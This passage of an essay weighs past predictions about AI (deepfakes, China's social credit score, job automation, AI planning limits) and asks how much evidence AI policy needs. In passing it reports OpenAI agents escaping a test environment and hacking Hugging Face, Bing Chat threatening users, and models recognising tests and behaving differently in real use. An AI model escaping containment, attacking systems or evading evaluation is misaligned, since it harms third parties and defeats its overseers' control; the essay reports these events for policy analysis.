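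The warnings may also have focused on the wrong use of AI. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Tappin, 2026) found, in two experiments with 14,779 people, that conversations with AI models could get people to take actions such as signing real petitions. The effects on attitudes did not predict the effects on behaviour, so experiments that ask only about opinions may not predict votes well. But the participants had agreed to have these conversations, whereas voters at home can end them.

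### The Chinese citizen score

In *On the Administration's Policy toward China* (2018), a speech at the think tank Herman Kahn started, Vice President Mike Pence said that China's rulers aimed to have an "Orwellian system" by 2020, which would control virtually every facet of life through a "social credit score". In the passage that The Tibet Post's *US Vice President warns world about China's true nature, bravely raises Tibet* quotes, his evidence was the promise in the official blueprint to let the trustworthy roam freely and make it hard for the discredited "to take a single step".

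Other versions were more specific. Brussee's paper *China's social credit score* collects claims from European parliamentary debates and online commentary, including one that a citizen whose score fell to 950 would face re-education.

China's government published a plan for a social credit system covering 2014 to 2020, but people who studied the regulations found no single national score. *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, from the German research institute MERICS, describes the system's main purpose as enforcing existing laws. In Asia Society's *'The Confusion is a Feature, not a Bug!'*, Jeremy Daum, a specialist in Chinese law, calls it above all a centralised set of administrative data. The system had hundreds of versions by late 2023, according to The Wire China (2023). The China Story's *Is China's Social Credit System As We Know It Dead?* says nobody intended to integrate it fully.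 When researchers asked local officials in 2019 what the system was, the officials asked whether the researchers could explain it.

At least one local government in China does score its residents, however. SCCEI's *Assessing China’s “National Model” Social Credit System* summarises a study of a town it calls Meritown, where the local government gives every adult a score that starts at 1,000 points. The researchers analysed the town's rules and conducted more than 100 interviews with residents and officials. Someone who read only the corrections to Pence's claim might think that no Chinese authority scores its citizens, but Meritown's system alone does not show that he was right.

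The commentators assumed that a government would achieve what it promised in its slogan, and that local experiments represented the whole country. They could have checked both assumptions at the time. Anyone who read Chinese could have compared the slogan with the regulations. Pence's wording is harder to refute because he described what the rulers aimed to do, and a government can aim at something it never achieves. The absence of the score doesn't mean that China's citizens have privacy. Brussee calls the score "more bogeyman than reality", but thinks that other surveillance practices are more invasive and deserve the attention it received.

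### Forty-seven per cent of jobs

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of automation. Many people repeated the figure as a forecast that almost half of all jobs would disappear.

Frey and Osborne, with help from other machine-learning researchers, judged whether computer-controlled equipment could do the tasks in each of 70 occupations, given enough data. They trained a statistical model on those judgements. The model used nine features of each occupation, such as how much originality or manual dexterity it requires, to estimate the probability that machines could do the work. They applied the model to 702 occupations and counted the jobs in those with a probability above 70 per cent.

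Frey and Osborne's result describes work that machines might be able to do, perhaps within a decade or two. They said they were not trying to estimate how many jobs would actually disappear. That number also depends on wages, the law and what customers will accept.

The figure depends heavily on the method, even as a measure of what machines could do. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) looked at the tasks individual workers perform instead of treating everyone in an occupation alike. They put the share of highly automatable jobs at 9 per cent. A claims clerk who spends half the day calming upset customers would probably count as automatable by the first method but might not by the second.

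American employers had about 136 million people on their payrolls in 2013 and more than 155 million in 2025, so the mass job losses in the popular version of the forecast had not happened by then. This growth doesn't refute the original estimate, because people may still hold jobs that machines could do, and two decades have not yet passed since 2013.

Total employment can also hold steady while particular groups lose jobs, so comparing workers whose jobs AI can do with other workers is more informative. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen did this with American payroll records in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). They found that among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed ones since late 2022. Employment among older workers in the same occupations had not fallen similarly.

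In *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), Massenkoff and McCrory, two economists at Anthropic, found no systematic rise in unemployment among workers highly exposed to AI, but found tentative signs that employers were hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs. Both can be true because a company can shrink a department by not replacing people who leave. Higher interest rates may explain part of the fall in hiring, and both studies appeared before the more capable agents of late 2026. So far the evidence supports the worry that AI makes it harder to get a first job, which is narrower than the worry the 47 per cent figure came to represent.

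### The harm that arrived

The researchers who consider the election fears exaggerated take sexual deepfakes seriously. Kapoor and Narayanan list sexual images made without consent among the real dangers of AI, and Simon and Altay describe fake nudes as a way to drive women out of public life. If Simon and Altay are right, deepfakes may affect politics more by deterring candidates than by deceiving voters.

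The word "deepfake" comes from a Reddit user who posted pornographic videos with celebrities' faces in 2017. Journalists soon warned that anyone with photographs online could become a victim. In 2019 the company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online for *The State of Deepfakes*, and 96 per cent were pornography made without the subject's consent. While many politicians worried about what deepfakes might do to elections, this count of how people were using them was already available.

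This warning had better evidence behind it than the one about elections because it was based on actual victims rather than on what the software could do. Fewer things also had to happen for it to come true. A fake picture can humiliate a classmate without reaching millions of people, even if everyone who sees it knows it is fake. It remained uncertain how far the practice would spread once it no longer took any skill.

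It spread widely, as the Telegram bot mentioned earlier had suggested. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok, the chatbot built into X, had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days. The group extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images and did not establish how many showed real people who had not consented. Even if only one in a hundred did, that would be 30,000 images.

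The European Union's ban on "nudification" apps, which make sexual images of real people without their consent, began to apply on 2 December 2026. The documented victims are the proof that the warning was right. The ban alone does not prove it, since the EU's AI Act also prohibits social scoring. Most of the ban's nine-year delay came after researchers had started counting victims.

### What AI supposedly could not do

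Predictions about AI's limits can fail too. In 2024 the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati and his colleagues argued in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* that language models cannot plan by themselves. They had tested this with Blocksworld, a set of puzzles about restacking blocks. GPT-4 solved only about a third of the puzzles, and hardly any when the researchers disguised them by changing the words for the moves, which suggested that it had been relying on familiar wording.

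Later that year, Kambhampati's group tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. It solved 97.8 per cent of the ordinary puzzles and 52.8 per cent of the disguised ones. The group classed it as a "large reasoning model", a different kind of system from the ones it had written about. The distinction is defensible, and the group deserves credit for publishing the result. But if a company had taken the original claim as a reason not to prepare for AI that plans, the claim would have stopped being useful within a few months.

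The ARC tests, which the AI researcher François Chollet began, measure how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the aim. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game, while the leading models scored under 1 per cent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 per cent with the standard one.

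The gap between the two scores shows how much a result can depend on the software around the model, which matters when comparing models. But either score is enough to show that the March result did not reveal a lasting limit. The figure of under 1 per cent was accurate for the models available in March, but it would have been a mistake to infer from it what later models could do.

Some critics reply that a machine that passes such a test still isn't really reasoning. As with scheming, they may have a philosophical case, but no test score could count against their view, so it predicts nothing about what AI will be able to do.

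### When a prediction has no date

Pence gave a date of 2020, the World Economic Forum's two-year forecast period ended in January 2026, and Frey and Osborne allowed a decade or two. The claim that language models cannot plan had no end date. Without a date, the prediction that AI will sway an election can be confirmed but never refuted, because its supporters can always ask for another year. The reverse is true of the claim that AI cannot plan. Checking both kinds of claim early therefore tends to favour the sceptics, while waiting long enough tends to favour people who expect dramatic change.

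One remedy is to judge a prediction by the period in which its author wanted people to act. Someone who called for emergency rules before the 2024 elections was implicitly predicting trouble in 2024. If a deepfake decided an election in 2032, the general idea would have been sound but the timing wrong, and a fair grader would record both. The same standard should apply to people who predict limits. Someone who advised a school or a ministry to ignore an AI ability for the next five years was wrong if that ability appeared in the first year.

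### Did the warnings prevent the harm?

Deepfakes may have done so little in 2024 because people had taken the warnings seriously. If so, quiet years are less informative, as some invented figures show. Suppose a sceptic thinks AI has a 2 per cent chance of disrupting any one election, and a worried expert thinks the chance is 30 per cent. The probability that ten unconnected elections all pass without disruption is then 82 per cent on the sceptic's estimate and 3 per cent on the expert's, so ten quiet elections would favour the sceptic by about 29 to 1. If precautions had halved the expert's figure to 15 per cent, the probability on her estimate would be 20 per cent, and the same result would favour the sceptic by only about 4 to 1.

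It therefore matters whether precautions had any effect, and researchers can look for signs that they did. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that political consultants, influencers and other creators limited their legal and reputational risks by making their use of AI obvious or by using it to promote someone. If warnings helped to create those risks, they may have led some creators to make satire instead of deceptive fakes. Kapoor and Narayanan gave a different explanation, which was that deceptive fakes bring little advantage in the first place.

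In the most famous case of 2024, up to 20,000 voters in New Hampshire received a call that used a copy of President Biden's voice to discourage them from voting. According to PolitiFact, a street magician made the recording in 20 minutes for $1, and the consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges. The call stood out partly because nobody repeated it. The punishment may have frightened off potential imitators, or they may have doubted that the call had worked.

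Comparing states is more informative. Between 2019 and 2025, twenty-six American states passed laws that prohibit deceptive AI content in elections or require its disclosure. Gueorguieva and colleagues found that candidates in states with such laws did not produce measurably less AI content overall, but did produce modestly less in federal races. This is only weak evidence against the idea that the laws restrained campaigns, because the laws mostly cover deceptive material, whereas the researchers counted all the AI content they could detect. Consultants also work in several states at once, so a law in one state may change what they do in another, which would make the laws look less effective than they are.

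Anyone who wants credit for preventing a harm should have said beforehand which precaution would prevent it. Suppose a campaigner warned in 2023 that voters would be deceived unless every AI ad carried a label. Most AI ads in the 2026 midterms had no label, so if voters were not deceived, labels cannot be the reason. A campaigner who had instead called for prosecuting people who fake a candidate's voice could point to the New Hampshire case.

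Warnings can also do harm. A survey that NHPR cites found that about 61 per cent of Americans were concerned that deepfakes had affected the midterms. People who expect fakes may also be more likely to believe a politician who dismisses a genuine recording as fake. Exaggerating the power of deepfakes, which is a form of criti-hype, could therefore reduce trust in elections even if the fakes change no votes. Researchers who credit warnings with preventing harm should also account for the harm that warnings cause.

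### Who picks the cases?

Kapoor and Narayanan support their argument with a list of earlier alarms about false information, including those over OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 and Meta's LLaMA in 2023. They also mention a 1912 US bill that would have made it a crime to edit a photograph without its subject's consent. All these alarms look excessive as predictions about politics. But a list of warnings about consent would include sexual deepfakes, and someone compiling it might think that the senators who let the 1912 bill die had overlooked a real harm.

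The five cases here were chosen for their fame or their outcomes, so they give no error rate, either for people who warn about AI or for people who doubt it. The citizen score is famous because it was wrong and the 47 per cent figure because so many people misread it, while sexual deepfakes are an obvious choice because the harm occurred. To estimate an error rate, researchers would have to collect all the predictions made in some past year without looking at the outcomes, set the rules for grading them, and only then count the failures. They would also need many more than five predictions. Even if five had been picked at random and three had failed, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 15 and 95 per cent.

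## How much evidence should policy wait for?

Governments have to make decisions about AI long before anyone can count how many predictions about it failed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls this problem the evidence dilemma. AI changes quickly, but evidence about its effects takes time to collect and assess. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work or do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious damage.

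More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which recommends no policies. It calls the evidence uneven. Researchers have good data on the harm from AI-generated media and on cybersecurity. For dangers that depend on what AI may do in future, they rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

AI companies have faced a version of this dilemma. In 2025 several of them added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Nobody had shown that the models would do so, but the safeguards were a small burden compared with an epidemic, so the possibility was enough to justify them. If the only remedy had been to scrap the models, the companies would probably have wanted more evidence.

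### Rules that produce evidence

When California's governor vetoed the state's AI safety bill in 2024, he said that its approach had to rest on empirical evidence and science. Several members of Congress had already objected that there was little evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply that a government that demands too much evidence before acting may never get that evidence.

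Companies hold much of the evidence and can choose what to publish. In 2023 Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published an explanation. It had no reason to write one, so a legislator who wanted to know why chatbots turn aggressive before regulating them would have been waiting for evidence that Microsoft was unlikely to provide.

A clean record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine times before it exploded in 1986. A shuttle with a one-in-twenty chance of exploding on each flight would still have a 63 per cent chance of surviving nine flights, so the record was weak evidence of safety.

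Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Ignorance about a danger may be a reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to adopt process rules, because they produce information. Casper and colleagues list 15 process measures, such as registering advanced models, reporting incidents, documenting how to shut a system down and protecting whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine, and the United States had adopted one, a government institute that studies AI.

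This argument is persuasive about information that companies already have, but the history offered alongside it is less persuasive. Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence to the tobacco industry's delaying tactics, and quote a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence". But by 1965 researchers had been comparing the death rates of smokers and non-smokers for more than a decade, whereas nobody has similar figures for AI systems escaping control. The comparison shows that an industry can abuse demands for evidence, but not that everyone who makes them is doing so.

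The two camps also disagree less than their slogans suggest. Casper and colleagues criticise a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 others, partly because five of them had industry ties that the article did not disclose. But Bommasani and his colleagues wanted a high standard of evidence only before "highly committal" policy, which leaves room for process rules. Many supporters of evidence-based policy also want governments to encourage testing before release, make companies publish their safety practices, and protect outside researchers who try to break a model's safeguards. Some want governments to write down in advance what they will do if particular evidence appears. People could agree on that response even if they disagree about whether the evidence will appear.

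Policymakers may disagree more about what counts as evidence than about how much of it they need. Health officials usually look for randomised trials or data on patients, while finance ministries also act on theoretical models of the economy. Nobody can run a trial of a catastrophe, so a government that applied the health standard to catastrophic risks would in effect be deciding never to act on them.

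### Preparing for harm without predicting it

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider probabilities of existential risk too unreliable for policy, so they prefer measures that don't depend on them. In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue for resilience, the capacity of a society to take a shock and keep working. A hospital that can run on paper for a week will survive an attack on its computers, whether or not the attackers used AI.

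Narayanan and Kapoor describe many policies as "no regret" because these policies help however AI develops. Examples include technical expertise in government, early warning systems, defences against known risks, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. Casper and colleagues also want the last two, even though they cite Narayanan and Kapoor among those who would have governments hold back.

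Narayanan and Kapoor oppose most attempts to limit who can build powerful AI. If everyone relies on a few companies' models, one flaw exposes everyone, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They would rather protect the likely targets. Restricting access to dangerous biological materials, for example, hinders a terrorist who learned the method from a chatbot as much as one who learned it from a website.

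Policies that build resilience need less evidence than most because they work under many assumptions, but some could still prove to be mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that promoting competition and openly released models would help if AI turns out to be a normal technology, but might make a superintelligent system harder to control. The case for these measures therefore depends on their forecast that AI will be a normal technology. Resilience also requires that some people survive to recover, so it is a poor response to the risk of extinction.

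Resilience also needs funding. The Knight Institute's 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, discusses why governments have been reluctant to invest in it. One likely reason is that a hospital drill costs money this year, while few voters notice an attack that fails. But *Radical Optionality* argues that governments can't wait until very powerful AI exists to start building the institutions that could govern it, because that work will take years.

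### Acting on a plausible threat

Defenders of the precautionary principle would act earlier still. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics Is the Precautionary Principle Helpful* quotes a well-known version, the Wingspread Declaration of the late 1990s. When an activity threatens health or the environment, the declaration calls for precautions "even if some cause and effect relationships are not established scientifically". It also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity. Applied to AI, a company would have to show that its new model is safe, even if no one had shown that it was dangerous.

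How much the precautionary principle forbids depends on two thresholds, one for the damage and one for the evidence. *Precautionary Principle*, jzhao.xyz's notes on a framework by the philosopher Neil Manson, lists some options for each, ranging from serious harm to the collapse of civilisation for the damage, and from a bare possibility to a model's prediction for the evidence. Anyone who sets both thresholds low will forbid almost everything.

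According to LSE's *Risky Business*, the philosopher Rupert Read and his co-authors think the precautionary principle should settle a question only in extreme situations, when the harm would be systemic rather than local. Faulty diagnostic software at one hospital would not qualify, but an AI system that nobody could shut down might.

The classic objection to precaution is that it can rule out both action and inaction. As in Hansson's test of alternative effects, the same technology might help one person design a pandemic virus or help another find a vaccine in time, so precaution gives a government reason both to stop and to continue. Even a safeguard can be risky, because if it only postpones an accident until AI is more powerful, the accident may be worse.

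Read's threshold does not remove the objection, because a pandemic is systemic too. A defender could answer that a short delay is reversible and extinction is not. This is a good argument for a delay of months, during which few people would miss out on a cure, but it weakens as the delay gets longer. A government choosing between two irreversible threats has to ask which is better supported, and that requires the evidence that the principle was supposed to make unnecessary.

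Some philosophers shift the burden of proof further. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) discusses work by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, and recommends assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity, then considering how humanity might be saved. This exercise may reveal missing safeguards, but it can't justify a law by itself because it assumes the point in dispute.

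Other critics accept regulation but not general precaution. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argues in *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) that rules for specific applications would manage the risks of language models better than overarching rules. Rules for a specific application need evidence only about that application, which is often available. But they can't prevent harm that a model causes inside a laboratory, before it has any application.

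### Forecasts, triggers and independent checks

A government that doesn't want to act yet can decide now what would make it act. Sarma and colleagues recommend this in RAND's 2026 review of AGI forecasting because they consider forecasting methods immature. They cite an analysis of 95 predictions about when human-level AI would arrive, which could not distinguish experts' forecasts from those of non-experts or from predictions that had already failed. They trust trends in computing power and investment more than any specific arrival date.

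Sarma and colleagues would use forecasts to build scenarios. They want governments to prepare for early AGI the way defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan, without first agreeing on how likely it is. This works only if officials prepare for several futures instead of picking the one that suits their budget.

Sarma and colleagues present the arguments for and against planning for AGI to arrive early. Being unprepared for AGI in the early 2030s could have severe consequences, and expertise and testing facilities would be useful even if it came in 2050. But money spent on a speculative danger can't be spent on a present one, and nobody can count the inventions that a bad rule prevented. Sarma and colleagues conclude that governments should begin with measures that help whether AGI comes early or late, and reconsider the rest when certain events occur.

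One of their triggers is an AI system that can complete, by itself, software projects lasting several weeks. Another is the automation of more than half of AI research. Either would mean revising plans that assume slow progress. The first may not be far off, since the highest estimate Naam discusses is already about one working week. But an official who adopts this trigger has to decide how often the system must succeed and who will measure its success rate. Otherwise people will argue about whether AI has met the trigger.

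Sarma and colleagues argue that triggers should start a reassessment rather than an automatic, fixed response, because AI systems have passed a series of milestones, including professional examinations, and none of these changed policy much. This approach is more flexible, but it also allows a government to reassess and do nothing.

Different policies also need different triggers. Sarma and colleagues would base security measures on what a model can do in the laboratory, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before it goes on sale. Help for displaced workers can wait until people start losing jobs, if the government has already built a system to pay them.

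A few small teams produce the most influential forecasting models, so Sarma and colleagues want outsiders to rerun the models, vary their assumptions and look for cases where they fail. The case of AI 2027 supports this advice, since an outside physicist found flaws in its model that many readers had missed. The outsiders also need to be independent. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and had access to most of the problems and answers. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its model's score.

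Language models did the primary drafting of RAND's review. Sarma and colleagues disclose that the drafts contained misattributed quotations and references to papers that did not exist. They say they checked every citation and saw no sign that the errors favoured one side. Still, the models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and they write that forecasting institutions should be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. This doesn't make the review's conclusions wrong, and readers can decide how much to check because the drafting process was disclosed.

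### The evidence each measure needs

The table shows how likely the $1 trillion disaster invented earlier would have to be for each of four measures to be worth its cost. The costs and effects of the measures are also invented.

| Measure | Cost | Share of the risk it removes | Chance of disaster at which it breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report incidents | $50 million | 2% | 0.25% |
| Compulsory safety tests | $1 billion | 30% | 0.33% |
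| Stricter liability | $2 billion | 10% | 2% |
| Pause in development | $300 billion | 50% | 60% |

On these figures, someone who puts the chance of disaster at 0.4 per cent should support reporting and tests, and someone who puts it at 3 per cent should also support stricter liability. Neither should support a pause. They can therefore agree on reporting and tests without agreeing on the risk. The table undervalues these two measures because it ignores what governments would learn from them.

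Justifying a reporting duty takes little more than evidence that incidents happen and that companies might not disclose them. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* uses this incident to show that American state laws may not cover such events and that the EU's reporting duty also has gaps. It cites two other incidents, including a breach of an Australian government health portal, as examples of the danger of underreporting.

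A law that requires companies to test their models should rest on evidence that the tests work. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, and that test results do not reliably predict how a model will behave in practice. Such a law may still be worthwhile, but officials should not treat a pass as proof of safety.

Courts decide liability after harm has happened, so they don't have to rely on forecasts. They still need proof of what caused the harm, which may be hard to get when several systems were involved. Liability also works badly for the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. It therefore suits harms that are common and limited, such as bad medical advice from a chatbot.

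A pause needs the most evidence. Its supporters have to show that the danger is likely enough to justify a pause, and that a pause would reduce the danger rather than just postpone it or move the work to another country. How likely is enough depends on how bad they think the disaster would be. For someone who counts extinction as 100 times as bad as the damage in the table, a pause would break even at a 0.6 per cent probability of extinction. Two people can therefore read the same evidence and disagree about a pause because they value future generations differently.

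### Company leaders' warnings as evidence

On 12 November 2026, four non-profits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that the non-profits want the court to ban the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their current best. They argue that the companies are breaking California's unfair competition law by endangering the public.

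The groups rely partly on what the companies' leaders have said. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who said in 2025 that there was a one in four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly", and Elon Musk, who said in 2023 that AI could lead to "civilization destruction".

Such statements directly prove only what someone said. In a separate complaint against OpenAI, the Florida Attorney General claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements and makes every other allegation "upon information and belief". A warning can also show that a company knew of a danger. If an AI system did cause a disaster, a company whose leader had predicted one could hardly claim that nobody foresaw it.

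A warning is much weaker evidence of whether the danger is real or how large it is. Amodei's figure is an opinion, and "really, really badly" could cover many outcomes. Even taken at face value, 25 per cent would not justify the pause in the table. It would if the pause cost $100 billion, because the threshold would then be 20 per cent. Musk said only what AI could do. Neither man's opinion shows what Meta or Google believed. Amodei may know more than outsiders because he sees unreleased models, but in that case the court should ask for the test results he has seen.

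The groups also cite a document that Anthropic filed with the American financial regulator before its stock market listing. It says that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover. This claim is about the size of the harm, not its probability. Companies also have a reason to list every conceivable danger in such filings, so that investors can't later complain that they weren't warned.

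People have been using executives' remarks in this way for years. In 2015 Sam Altman, who later became head of OpenAI, said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Courthouse News' *OpenAI sued over data collection practices* describes a 2023 suit that quoted the remark. In Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a Hawaii resident also quotes it, but admits that Altman was probably joking. Altman made the remark months before OpenAI existed, so it is not evidence of what the company knew about its products.

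The Hawaiian plaintiff made better use of OpenAI's words by asking the court to make the company follow safety standards it had publicly endorsed. A judge can check whether a company has kept a promise without deciding how dangerous AI is. OpenAI replied that regulating AI was a political question for Congress and the president.

The attack on Hugging Face is stronger evidence than any of these remarks because it happened, and OpenAI called it a "warning shot". It shows that one company failed to contain its agents, which supports a demand for better containment or for the outside supervision Florida has requested. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that after Florida's request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. To justify a freeze on all five companies, the groups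 would also need to show that no lesser measure would be enough.

If courts treated warnings as proof, executives would soon stop giving them. Casper and colleagues quote lawyers who already advise companies against recording dangers in writing, because an opponent could use the records in court. A legal duty to document dangers would make that advice harder to follow.
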